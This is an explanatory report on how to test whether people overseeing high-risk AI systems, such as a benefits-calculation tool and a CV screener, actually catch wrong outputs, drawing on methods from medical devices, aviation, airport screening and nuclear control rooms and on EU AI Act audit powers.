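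Dhanorkar criticises controlled studies of oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, so published results are a weak substitute for a company's own test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after updates or changes of staff, and that results may not transfer from one context to another. An office where most applicants are self-employed, for example, might get much worse results than the one where the company ran its test.

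They also warn that, in hindsight, anyone could justify almost any oversight arrangement as the best possible one. The company can guard against this by writing down its pass mark, its measures and the number of participants before the test begins.

#### Sometimes there is no agreed right answer

It's often less clear whether an output is fair than whether an amount is correct. Langer, Baum and Schlicker think signal detection can still apply if the test's designers first choose a standard of fairness. One standard could be that families in the same circumstances receive the same amount wherever the parents were born. The designers can then copy a file, change only the mother's country of birth and lower the proposed amount. Under this standard the lower amount is an error, and the test can measure whether officials notice it. Officials will need a screen that shows similar cases, since nothing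 in the single file would look wrong.

Groups may be treated unfairly even when no single proposal is wrong. To test whether an interface helps officials notice this, the designer could prepare a series of monthly dashboards, some with a gap in refusal rates above an agreed limit, and count how often officials report the gap and how often they raise a false alarm. The result applies only to that measure of unfairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum ask whether a monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one type of unfairness, and the same question applies to an interface.

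Reviewers may disagree about the right answer, for example on fraud flags. Dropping the disputed cases would give clearer results but make the test easier than the real work. The company could instead keep them and report them separately, along with how often the reviewers disagreed.

### Why override rates, usability and trust are not enough

Tests with seeded errors take time and money, so companies have reason to rely on figures they already have or can collect with a questionnaire. The most tempting is the override rate, which the system records automatically, but it doesn't show whether officials reject the right proposals. With interface A, officials rejected 64 of 400 proposals, an override rate of 16%, and caught 28 of the 40 errors. An official who picked 64 proposals at random would have the same rate but would catch only about 6 errors. A low rate is also ambiguous, because it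 can mean that the software is accurate or that nobody reads the files. A sudden change in the rate is more useful. If it falls from 16% to 4% in a month when the software hasn't changed, the office has good reason to run a test with seeded errors.

Usability questionnaires measure whether people find a screen pleasant, quick and easy to learn. These qualities matter because officials may avoid or misuse a screen they dislike, but a high score doesn't show that the screen helps with oversight. A screen with an amount and one large "confirm" button could score very well, and the prompts that are most effective at making people think again often annoy them.

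Reported trust has a different problem, because the right level of trust depends on the system. An interface that increases officials' trust may help if the software is wrong in one case out of a thousand, but may do harm if it is wrong in one out of five. People can also misjudge how much a system has influenced them, as the interviews with clinicians in the knee MRI study suggest. Questionnaires can help a company find out why officials missed an error, but the company first has to know which errors they missed.

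## How do other safety-regulated fields test interfaces?

A nurse can like an infusion pump and still set it to the wrong dose. Regulators therefore want to see how people use the pump, even if its manufacturer would prefer a questionnaire to a test with planted errors. Medicine, airport security, aviation and nuclear power each have an established way of checking this, and a provider could use parts of all four to test AI oversight.

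### Medical devices

Medical device manufacturers follow a process called usability engineering, or human factors engineering in the United States. The international standard IEC 62366-1 describes this process, and regulators outside the US widely accept the standard, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL (2023). The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains the process in detail and is free to read.

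The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers have a legal duty to include usability in a device's design requirements. That duty comes from ISO 13485, a quality standard that US regulation incorporates, as FDA officials explained in the public briefing *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026).

The manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, meaning those that could seriously harm a patient or user if someone did them wrongly or not at all. Severity matters more than probability because manufacturers can rarely predict how often people will make an error, and they discover many errors only by watching someone use the device. The same approach suits AI oversight well. For the aid software, "reject a wrong refusal that would leave a family without its main income" would be a critical task even if nobody knew how often the software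 makes such refusals.

The manufacturer then tests early versions with users and removes the hazards it finds, preferably by changing the design. Warnings and training are the last resort, since people forget them. Emergo by UL, a consultancy in this field, says that devices rarely pass the final test without at least one earlier round of testing. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim seems plausible.

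In the final test, which the FDA calls validation and others call summative testing, representative users perform every critical task with the finished design in realistic conditions. Several of the FDA's recommendations would improve a test of the aid software too:

- The company's own employees don't take part, except where they are the only users.
- Participants get the same training as real users, followed by a gap of an hour or several days so that they can forget some of it.
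- Nobody asks them to think aloud, because people don't do that at work.
- The company defines success for each task before the test.
- Observers also record close calls, in which someone makes an error and recovers in time.

Interviews come afterwards and can't replace observation, because participants sometimes make several errors without noticing any of them.

#### Why 15 people

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. Nurses and patients who use the same pump count as two groups, so its manufacturer needs at least 30 people.

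The figure of 15 participants comes from an experiment Faulkner published in 2003, in which 60 people used a piece of software. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and the worst sample found 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average but only 55% in the worst case. Doubling the sample from 15 to 30 added about two percentage points to the average. The FDA calls 15 a practical minimum and says it would be extremely difficult to calculate a statistically correct number for a particular device.

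Other regulators that follow the international standard don't specify a sample size, according to *What is an appropriate sample size?*, a chapter on usability testing. The FDA's figure presumably still applies after the agency revised its guidance in August 2026. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports no fundamental change to what the agency expects of validation tests. The three changes listed in Research Collective's *Revised human factors guidance* (2026) concern definitions, documentation and a deleted report template.

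A test with 15 people can reveal problems but is too small to measure how common they are. If a confusing screen misleads one user in 20, there is only a 54% chance that it will mislead anyone in a group of 15 (1 − 0.95¹⁵). A provider that wants to state a hit rate needs the larger samples described in the previous section.

#### What counts as passing

The FDA sets no pass mark, but the results should show no errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent or reduce. When such an error occurs, the manufacturer has to find its cause, change the design and test the changed part again. A promise of extra training or clearer instructions doesn't count without new test data, and neither does a promise to fix the problem in the next version.

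In one hypothetical example from the guidance, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they and two participants who made no error say that the menu confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the menu, and nobody makes the error in the next test. In another example, people skip the disinfectant wipe before a blood test even though they have read the warning. No change to the meter is likely to alter that habit, so the manufacturer can argue that the meter's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

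Suppose 2 of 15 benefits officials overlook the fourteen-month-old household record. The company would have to ask the two what they looked at, make the date more prominent and test again, rather than simply report that 87% noticed the record. It would learn more from this than from a percentage if a designer can remove the cause of the error. But some wrong amounts look just like correct ones, and a few officials will miss them on any screen, so the company needs to measure how often they miss those errors.

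#### When the algorithm changes but the screen doesn't

The FDA's newer guidance, from May 2026, sorts applications into three categories by how much human factors information the manufacturer should submit. In one of its examples, a manufacturer improves the detection algorithm in software that finds lesions in the gut but does not change the interface. The FDA puts this in the lowest category, so the manufacturer need only submit a short justification and a summary. Replacing an infusion pump's monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen falls into the highest category, which calls for a full report with a new validation test.

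That makes sense for errors in operating a device, but less for oversight. A doctor who has seen the improved software find almost everything may search less carefully for what it misses. The new algorithm may also miss different lesions from the old one, so her experience of where to look could mislead her. FDA officials stressed that the categories determine what a manufacturer submits, not what it should test. But a provider of high-risk AI that copied only the submission rule could change how well overseers catch errors without measuring the effect.

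### Airport baggage screening

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so airports measure their performance with threat image projection. Software adds the X-ray image of a weapon or explosive to the image of a passenger's bag, or shows a complete image of a bag that doesn't exist. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat. The software then tells her that the threat was fictional, or that she missed one, and records her response. If the bag is real, she still has to judge it without the added image.

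In the EU, the legal basis for threat image projection is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which contains the detailed rules on aviation security. Point 12.5 covers the general principles and composition of threat image projection, as listed in the Gibraltar Laws copy. Britain has an approved library of fictional threats for its screening equipment, according to the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software*.

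Screeners are tested during their normal shifts. Unlike a laboratory test, this requires no recruitment, and the screeners are as tired or distracted as usual. Little is public about the detection rates that airports must reach or that screeners achieve, and publishing them could help an attacker choose an airport.

If a screener detects 64 of 80 fictional threats in a month, her hit rate is 80%, but 80 images are too few for a manager to rank her below a colleague with 85%. The rate also depends on the combination of screener, machine and working conditions. To find out whether a new display helps, the airport would have to show similar images on old and new displays and compare the results.

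#### Planted errors in live casework

The benefits office could mix files on fictional families into its officials' normal work. Officials review the 4,000 real files anyway, so 40 fictional files at five minutes each would add only 3 hours and 20 minutes, compared with 333 hours for the test in the previous section.

AESIA wants its forced-error mode kept out of live systems because a planted error could become a real one. Using a fictional family's file largely avoids this risk, as long as the payment system ignores it, because there is nobody to underpay. But the official can't phone a mother who doesn't exist, so the file can contain only errors the official can find in documents. Planting a wrong amount in a real family's file would be more realistic and more dangerous, because the family would lose money if the software failed to correct the amount before payment.

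False alarms are harder to measure this way. When a screener stops a real bag, a colleague can open it and see whether it contains a knife, but someone has to recalculate the aid to find out whether an official was right to reject a real proposal. The office could do this for a random sample of rejections.

Aviation security rules also limit long, unbroken reviewing, a cause of missed errors that no display can remove. Under the UK rules, people who screen cargo by X-ray should normally spend no more than 20 minutes at a time reviewing a continuous flow of images, followed by at least 10 minutes away from them. Article 14 has no equivalent limit for an official who reviews many files in a row.

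### Aircraft flight decks

The European rule on flight-crew error, CS 25.1302, dates from September 2007. Harris, in *Human factors for flight deck certification*, traces it to a 1996 report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned after several accidents involving airliners that were high-technology at the time. The FAA added a parallel rule in 2013. The FAA (2013) explains that earlier US rules already covered equipment, training and pilots' qualifications, but a working group had pointed out that the design itself can contribute to errors.

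A manufacturer must satisfy both rules before a large aircraft can be certified and sold. Under the US text in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, trained crew members must be able to perform all the tasks the equipment is for. Information must be clear and unambiguous, "at a resolution and precision appropriate to the task". Controls and information must be accessible in a way that fits how urgent, frequent and long the tasks are.

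These phrases are more useful to a designer than "appropriate human-machine interface tools". A score of "92%" would fail the precision test if the official can't act differently at 92% than at 88%. A stop button three menus deep would do poorly on urgency if the software pays families automatically after 30 seconds.

The rule aims to reduce errors and to let crews "detect and manage their errors" when they still occur (FAA, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, 2013). The second aim also applies to overseers. An official who confirms €310 by mistake should be able to notice the mistake and undo it before the payment is sent.

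#### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes an "acceptable means of compliance", a method it will accept, though a manufacturer may propose another. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* contains the one for large aeroplanes and covers certification planning, the design of controls and displays, and error management. The manufacturer and the authority plan early which features need close examination. A familiar display may need only a description or a comparison with an approved one, but pilots need to evaluate a novel one in a simulator or in flight.

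Manufacturers can also predict crew errors before anyone flies. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, offers a method that covers what a qualified crew might do wrongly or fail to do in normal and abnormal conditions. In a memorandum, EASA also asks manufacturers to validate their assumptions about how crews will recognise, diagnose and respond to failures, according to *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*. An AI provider makes the same kind of assumption when it writes in its risk file that "the official will notice" a wrong amount.

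There is no numerical pass mark here either. EASA's *CS 27.1301 Function and installation*, its guidance on the sister rule for helicopters, says that showing compliance with requirements about human abilities "is subject to interpretation". Findings may vary with how novel, complex or integrated the design is, so the result depends a good deal on experienced people at the authority. It is also hard to tell how much the rule has improved safety, because aircraft, training and procedures have all changed since 2007.

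### Nuclear control rooms

In a nuclear plant, a crew may have to work together for hours to bring a reactor under control, so testing one display at a time isn't enough. US regulations require a control room design that reflects state-of-the-art human factors principles. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff review a plant's human factors programme against NUREG-0711, guidance that covers the design from early analysis to monitoring after the plant opens.

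"Integrated system validation" comes towards the end. Crews work through scenarios in a realistic simulator of the whole control room, using the plant's own procedures. The scenarios include routine operation, failed instruments and accidents. The crews should resemble the people who will run the plant, so the designers can't stand in for them.

The applicant sets acceptance criteria in advance. The design passes or fails on some measures, such as whether the crew completes an important safety action in the time available. Others, such as workload, mainly help to explain what went wrong. The applicant then has to assess each problem it finds and correct the important ones. A successful validation is good evidence about the scenarios it included, but serious accidents are so rare that there may never be evidence of how well a plant's crews would do in scenarios that were not tested.

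In a benefits office, testing the whole arrangement would reveal problems that a test of the screen would miss. Suppose officials correct 30 of 40 wrong amounts and the department head reverses 12 of those corrections. A test with individual officials would give a hit rate of 75%, but only 18 of the 40 families (45%) would get the right amount.

### Which high-risk AI systems these regimes already cover

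Medical devices are the clearest case because most AI devices that need assessment by a notified body (an outside body that checks products before sale) are also high-risk under the AI Act, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains. The AI insulin pump in AESIA's example would probably be one of these devices, so its manufacturer would have to meet both the medical device rules and the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2028.

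EU guidance on how the two laws fit together says that both require manufacturers to document usability engineering, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A manufacturer could therefore use one final test for both, but an ordinary usability test may not be enough for Article 14. Such a test might check that a doctor can enter a dose correctly but never present her with a wrong dose from the AI. The manufacturer would have to include wrong doses in the test and treat rejecting them as a critical task.

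This overlap may not last. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that a December 2025 Commission proposal would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements that the device rules already match. Usability tests check for harm to patients and users, so they could support a claim that the device rules match the AI Act on health and safety. But they provide little evidence of whether doctors would notice that a device works worse for one ethnic group.

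Aircraft and airport screening equipment fall under the part of Annex I where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. The Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) adds another such provision to the civil aviation law. An AI that marks suspicious objects in X-ray images could come under a regime that already tests people with fictional threats.

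Annex I doesn't list nuclear plants, but an AI safety component in one could still be high-risk under Annex III, which covers the supply of electricity. NUREG-0711 is American guidance and has no legal force in the EU. Recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits have no comparable tradition of testing interfaces.

### What carries over to AI oversight

The table sets out how the benefits office or its supplier could adapt each method.

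| Field | People tested | What counts as passing | Possible version for the aid software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | At least 15 from each user group (FDA) | No serious use errors that better design could prevent | Officials from each kind of office face every type of error that could cost a family its income |
| Baggage screening | Working screeners | A detection rate, rarely public | Fictional families appear among real files throughout the year |
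| Flight decks | Qualified pilots | The authority accepts the evidence | The provider lists every point where it assumes that an official will notice an error, then checks the doubtful ones |
| Nuclear control rooms | Whole crews | Criteria set in advance | A team, including its manager, works through a simulated month |

Pilots and reactor operators hold licences, and screeners have mandatory training. The AI Act requires deployers to choose competent overseers but creates no licence for them. A test with well-trained officials is therefore weak evidence of how overseers would perform in an office that gives new staff half a day's introduction. The FDA's approach is better for testing AI oversight, because test participants receive only the training that real users would get.

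The aid company also sells to many offices. If large city offices, small rural ones and offices that rely on temporary staff use the software differently, they would count as three groups under the FDA's method, and the test would need at least 45 participants. Most companies can afford that, but an office that builds its own dashboard would still need a separate test.

Updates are a bigger problem. A flight deck can stay much the same for years, while the aid company might change its model every month, and twelve full tests a year would be unrealistic. The company could instead run a short test with planted errors after every update, and repeat the full test when the screen changes or the software starts making new kinds of error. Including fictional families in live work would add a safeguard, because it would reveal a falling hit rate even after an update that nobody had thought important.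 None of the four fields has shown that this combination works for AI, so the company would have to check whether the short test predicts the result of the full one.

Hazards are also less familiar. A library of threat images can include most known weapons, though it needs new ones from time to time. The aid software may fail in a way nobody has imagined, for instance after the tax register's format changes. Officials who have practised on children missing from a file and old income records might then have learned to find only those errors. Testers should keep adding new cases from complaints and successful appeals.

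None of these methods solves the problem of outputs on which experts disagree. Testers can establish whether a bag contains a knife or whether a crew cooled the reactor in time, but there may be no such fact about whether a family's application was suspicious enough to investigate. The company can still test part of the official's work. The FDA recommends asking users open, neutrally worded questions about what they have understood when their behaviour can't reveal it. After an official has dealt with a fraud flag, the company could ask her what triggered it, what evidence there was against it and what would have changed her mind. Her answers would show whether the screen gave her what she needed to judge the flag, even if two experienced colleagues would have decided the case differently.

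## How could an auditor or regulator check a particular product?

The company that makes the family-aid software assesses for itself whether the official's screen meets Article 14. A market surveillance authority that examines the screen later will have to judge it from documents, records and perhaps its own test.

### Who checks before the sale

The first three rows of the table follow the European Commission's *Article 43*. The last row follows the new wording in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

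| System | Who assesses it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits | The provider alone | Article 43(2), Annex VI |
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Article 43(1), Annex VI or VII |
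| Other biometric systems | A notified body | Article 43(1), Annex VII |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires | Article 43(3) |

No harmonised standard covers human oversight yet. If none does by December 2027, the provider of a face-recognition system will have to use a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The missing standard also affects manufacturers under product laws that let them avoid an outside body by following standards. They can do so only if they also apply standards or specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

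A notified body may have little expertise in testing with people, even if it knows a lot about AI. The Omnibus added Annex XIV, a list of codes that define which systems each body may assess. The codes distinguish product laws, kinds of biometric system and AI techniques, including generative and agentic AI, but none refers to tests with users. Other rules on designation may cover expertise in user testing.

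Bodies that already assess products must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the Omnibus's entry into force. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts the entry into force at 27 July 2026, so the deadline is 27 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin.

Under Article 43(6), the Commission can also require notified bodies to assess systems under points 2 to 8, which providers currently assess themselves. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. Evidence that providers had approved ineffective interfaces would be a strong reason to use this power.

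### What authorities can demand after the sale

An auditor or regulator can start by requesting the technical documentation, which under Article 11(1) must demonstrate that the system complies. For an interface, the most useful parts are the assessment of oversight measures (Annex IV, point 2(e)) and the test reports (point 2(g)).

Market surveillance authorities can also demand information, inspect a company remotely or on site, and open an investigation. These powers come from Article 14(4) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, and from Article 74 of the AI Act. The new Article 75a describes how the Commission's AI Office may use them. The Office's inspectors can enter business premises, copy data and ask staff to explain documents.

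Article 75a also lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors, and order a company to provide access to its AI system and to keep relevant data. The article doesn't mention tests with users, but access to the system and an outside psychologist would make them possible. The power to make a company keep data matters because deployers may delete their logs after six months. A national authority would need another legal basis to issue such an order.

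If one company made both a CV-screening tool and the general-purpose model behind it, the AI Office supervises that company (Article 75(1)). The national authority still supervises the employer that uses the tool, unless the employer belongs to the same corporate group as the tool's maker. Two authorities could therefore investigate the same failure of oversight, with the AI Office examining the tool's interface and the national authority examining whether recruiters had enough time to use it. A national authority that suspects the interface is at fault can ask the AI Office to assess it, and the AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

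Article 77 covers bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body investigating discrimination in hiring. They can request any documentation they need from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body could ask, for example, whether recruiters corrected wrong scores as often for women as for men.

The provider also has to monitor its product after the sale. Article 72(3) requires a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. If the template covers only the model's accuracy, many providers will probably never measure whether overseers catch the model's errors.

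### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues' 2025 paper on compliance testing describes two ways to judge oversight. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that overseers have had training and have been told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap and familiar, but a product can pass even if its overseers miss most errors.

The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they detect and correct wrong outputs. This provides evidence of whether oversight works, but specialists in user studies need to design the experiment and interpret the results. The results may also apply only to the setting tested.

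Online compliance checkers are among the cheapest checks. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Eight were questionnaires, and the team used these to collect 48 reports on six invented cases, including a provider of CV-screening software. The tools often oversimplified the law, and their recommendations often repeated legal duties without concrete next steps. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on them may create a "false sense of compliance". These tools mostly help companies find out which duties apply, so their weaknesses aren't evidence against a more thorough checklist.

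*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) offers a much more thorough checklist. The team worked with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 items and 488 questions for providers of recruitment systems. The table paraphrases five of these questions and adds invented answers.

| Question | An answer that sounds good | What the auditor still doesn't know |
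|---|---|---|
| Does the system offer alternatives instead of a single prediction? (14.4.b.2) | "It shows three possible rankings" | Whether recruiters look past the first |
| What information does the overseer get to reduce automation bias? (14.4.b.3) | "An explanation of every score" | Whether the explanations expose wrong scores or make them more convincing |
| Does more than one person oversee each case, and what happens if they disagree? (14.4.b.5) | "Two recruiters review each rejection" | Whether the second simply copies the first |
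| How does the overseer learn that she should disregard or override an output? (14.4.d.4) | "Doubtful applications have a red mark" | How many wrong scores have no mark |
| Can she change outputs outside predefined exceptions, for instance to correct a misread CV? (14.4.d.6) | "Yes, in the edit menu" | Whether she notices that the tool misread the CV |

Most of the questions are open and require the provider to describe and justify its choices, which makes them more useful than a list of boxes to tick. But none of the six questions on automation bias covers how often recruiters accept wrong suggestions. Two questions under Article 13 come closer, covering how the provider verifies that users interpret outputs correctly and how often it tests this. Punzi and colleagues leave an empirical evaluation of their checklist to future work. Auditors should also verify the checklist's references, since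 it numbers the Act's recital on human oversight 65 instead of 73.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give clear enough results. They don't specify the details. A checklist can also give a clear but wrong result, which wouldn't prompt an experiment under this approach. Every answer in the table could be true of a tool even if the recruiters using it miss most errors.

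A checklist is better at showing that a product fails, for instance because it has no way to stop the system, than at showing that it works. It makes sense to start with a checklist, since a product that fails it doesn't need an experiment. If the product passes, an experiment is worthwhile whenever safety depends on a person noticing errors and a missed error could do serious harm, even if the checklist left no doubts.

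### Who has to act

A screen can have all the right controls and still fail because nobody knows whose job it is to use them. Gaube and colleagues provide a template that helps an auditor find such gaps. The first part covers the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and their organisation. The second covers the overseers, including their tools, authority and reporting lines. The third covers how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

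The user can fill in the oversight sections separately for each of three levels. In hiring, a manager oversees the AI's use for individual applicants, a technician watches for trends, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is a fairness issue.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four example cases, including a hiring system that scores recorded job interviews. When they wrote down the roles and decision thresholds for that system, they found that two designated overseers could each leave responsibility to the other. They don't specify which two, but their completed form shows how this could happen.

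Poor sound makes the system's transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. The hiring manager can ignore an individual applicant's score. The technician and the compliance officer can each stop the whole system, but the form tells them to use their discretion and doesn't say who must act first or how soon. If the scores of non-native speakers fall, the technician may wait for the compliance officer to call it a fairness problem, while the compliance officer waits for the technician to confirm that something is wrong.

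Both could have a working stop button, so an auditor who looked only at the screen would find nothing wrong. The employer could close the gap by naming one person who must stop the system within an hour if transcription errors for any group exceed a set limit.

The template has had only a limited trial, because members of the research team completed the forms themselves. The team also allows users to skip points that seem irrelevant, and its own hiring form has no separate entry for the overseers' authority. An auditor should insist on that entry. Even a complete form shows only who is supposed to act, and the people it names may not know they have that role.

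### An illustration: auditing a CV-screening tool in four steps

The tool and all the numbers in this example are invented. The tool reads job applications, scores each from 0 to 100 and suggests "invite" or "reject". A recruiter makes the decision. The tool sometimes misreads CVs with two columns. A nurse with twelve years' experience scores 41 instead of 83 because the tool missed half of her jobs.

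#### Step 1: inspect the documents and the interface

The auditor collects the technical documentation, the instructions for use and the monitoring plan, and gets access to the version on sale. For each risk the provider identified, the auditor looks for an oversight measure in the documents, then checks whether it appears on the screen. For example, the documentation says recruiters will compare doubtful scores with the original CV, but the screen doesn't mark any score as doubtful, and recruiters have to go through two menus to open the CV.

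The product fails this step if a serious risk has no oversight measure, or if a measure depends on information that the recruiter doesn't have. The nurse's case meets the second condition, so the provider should correct the screen before anyone pays for an experiment.

Punzi and colleagues point out that when a tool uses another company's model, the Act entitles the tool's provider only to fairly general information about that model (Annex XII), while authorities can get more (Annex XI). A private auditor may therefore be unable to check whether the tool's explanations reflect how the model produced its scores. An inspection also cannot show whether recruiters will notice the information on the screen or use the controls.

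#### Step 2: try a task for each ability in Article 14(4)

Suppose the provider has marked two-column CVs as doubtful and put the original CV beside the score. Five recruiters who have had only the normal training do one task for each ability, using a copy of the system with fictional applicants. The auditor watches without helping.

| Ability | Task | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Name a type of CV that the tool misreads, and find out whether scores changed last week | The recruiter can't find this information |
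| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Say when relying on the score is risky, and show how to check it | Her only support is a general warning at login |
| (c) Interpret the output | Explain the difference between scores of 76 and 78 | She thinks the second applicant is better, although the tool can't reliably separate them |
| (d) Decide against the output | Add the nurse's missing jobs and change "reject" to "invite" | The tool restores the old score overnight |
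| (e) Intervene or stop | Halt the tool while 200 applications are waiting | Unscored applications disappear, or rejection emails still go out |

Five people can reveal a missing or broken control, but they are too few to estimate how often recruiters in general would succeed. The recruiters also know from the tasks that there is something to find or change, whereas in daily work nobody would tell them to doubt the nurse's score.

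#### Step 3: run a test with seeded errors

The auditor sets the pass marks in advance. Twenty recruiters from the kinds of employer that buy the tool then each review 200 fictional applications, of which ten are wrongly marked "reject" and ten are wrongly marked "invite". A similar group does the same work with a plain list of applications.

The recruiters correct 170 of the 200 wrong invitations (20 recruiters with ten each) but only 30 of the 200 wrong rejections. Their overall hit rate of 50% hides how few wrong rejections they correct. The tool puts suggested invitations at the top of the list, where recruiters read the CVs closely, and few recruiters scroll down to the rejections. In real hiring, an employer would probably discover a wrong invitation at the interview but might never learn of a wrong rejection. The auditor therefore needs a separate pass mark for each kind of error.

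The product also fails if recruiters do no better than with the plain list, if they reject too many correct suggestions, or if they correct far fewer errors for one group of applicants than for another. Here, the provider could place some suggested rejections among the applications that recruiters read first, then repeat the test.

A pass would be good evidence about these recruiters and these types of error. It would not show how recruiters behave after six months, or whether they would notice a type of error that the auditor hadn't thought of. The estimates also have a margin of error, as they did in the test of the aid software.

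#### Step 4: review the logs after deployment

Six months later, the auditor examines one employer's logs. In one month, recruiters confirmed 9,000 suggested rejections, and in 7,650 of them (85%) the original CV was never on their screen long enough to read. He then has experienced recruiters reassess a random sample of 300 of the 9,000 rejected applicants without seeing the scores. They would have invited 12 (4%), which suggests around 360 wrong rejections that month, although a sample this size gives only a rough estimate.

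These results are a failure even without an official threshold, because most applicants received no real human review. The step also fails if the logs lack the detail needed to reconstruct decisions. Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that many organisations can show that someone overrode an output, but far fewer can show what that person saw and whether they could still intervene. Phiri promotes a framework for recording such details and so has an interest in the problem, but the point is sound. If the log doesn't record whether the rejection email had already gone out, nobody can tell whether the recruiter had a real chance to stop it.

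Logs can't show what a recruiter was thinking. If a CV stayed open for three minutes, she may have read it carefully or been on the phone.

### Objections to mandatory testing

**The law sets no threshold for "effective".** An authority doesn't need an exact threshold to recognise that recruiters who correct 15% of wrong rejections are doing badly, and regulators of medical devices and aircraft also work without numerical pass marks. But a provider could reasonably complain if it were fined for missing a pass mark that nobody had announced, so for borderline results it would be fairer to order improvements before considering a fine. The AI Office can also accept a binding commitment under Article 75b, for example to redesign the list and repeat the test. National authorities may judge the same result differently until standards or court decisions settle the question.

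**Testing may be too expensive for small companies.** Twenty recruiters working seven hours at €40 an hour would cost €5,600, and fifteen days of a specialist's time at €800 a day would add €12,000. The total of €17,600, which doesn't include comparing the screen with another, could be a heavy burden for a company with three employees. The Omnibus lets small and mid-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, but it doesn't exempt them from Article 14, and a wrongly rejected applicant suffers the same harm whatever the company's size. Shared sets of test cases would reduce the cost, and testing in a regulatory sandbox might too. Every member state must have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027.

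**Providers will design for the test.** If they know that auditors use two-column CVs, they may add a warning for those and ignore every other kind of misreading. The warning would help, since real applicants also send two-column CVs, but test results could improve while other errors remain as common as before. To limit this, auditors can keep some cases secret, add new ones from complaints, and compare the test with the logs.

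The provider doesn't control the employer's staff, so the auditor shouldn't blame it for every failure in step 4. If recruiters do badly in both the test and the office, the screen is the more likely cause. If they do well in the test but badly in the office, the auditor should first look at workload, training and authority, which are the employer's responsibility. This comparison isn't conclusive, because people tend to be more careful in a test. But if the provider's monitoring shows that recruiters at most of its customers stop opening CVs, the provider can foresee that behaviour and has to design for it.

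**Updates can make test results out of date.** Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, but a smaller update could change which errors the tool makes. The tool may also change without its provider doing anything, if the company that supplies the underlying model updates that model. An audit report should therefore name the version tested, and the logs should record the version behind each score. Short tests after each update would help here, as with the aid software.

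**Planted errors can harm people.** Fictional applicants, like the fictional families in the benefits office, are safer than false scores for real people. But if a recruiter invites the top ten from a live ranking and two of them don't exist, two real people lose their interviews. The tool has to remove the fictional applicants and fill their places before anyone sends invitations. Reassessing a random sample of past decisions, as in step 4, avoids planting errors. It may reveal real people whom the employer wrongly rejected, and the employer should contact them while the job is still open.
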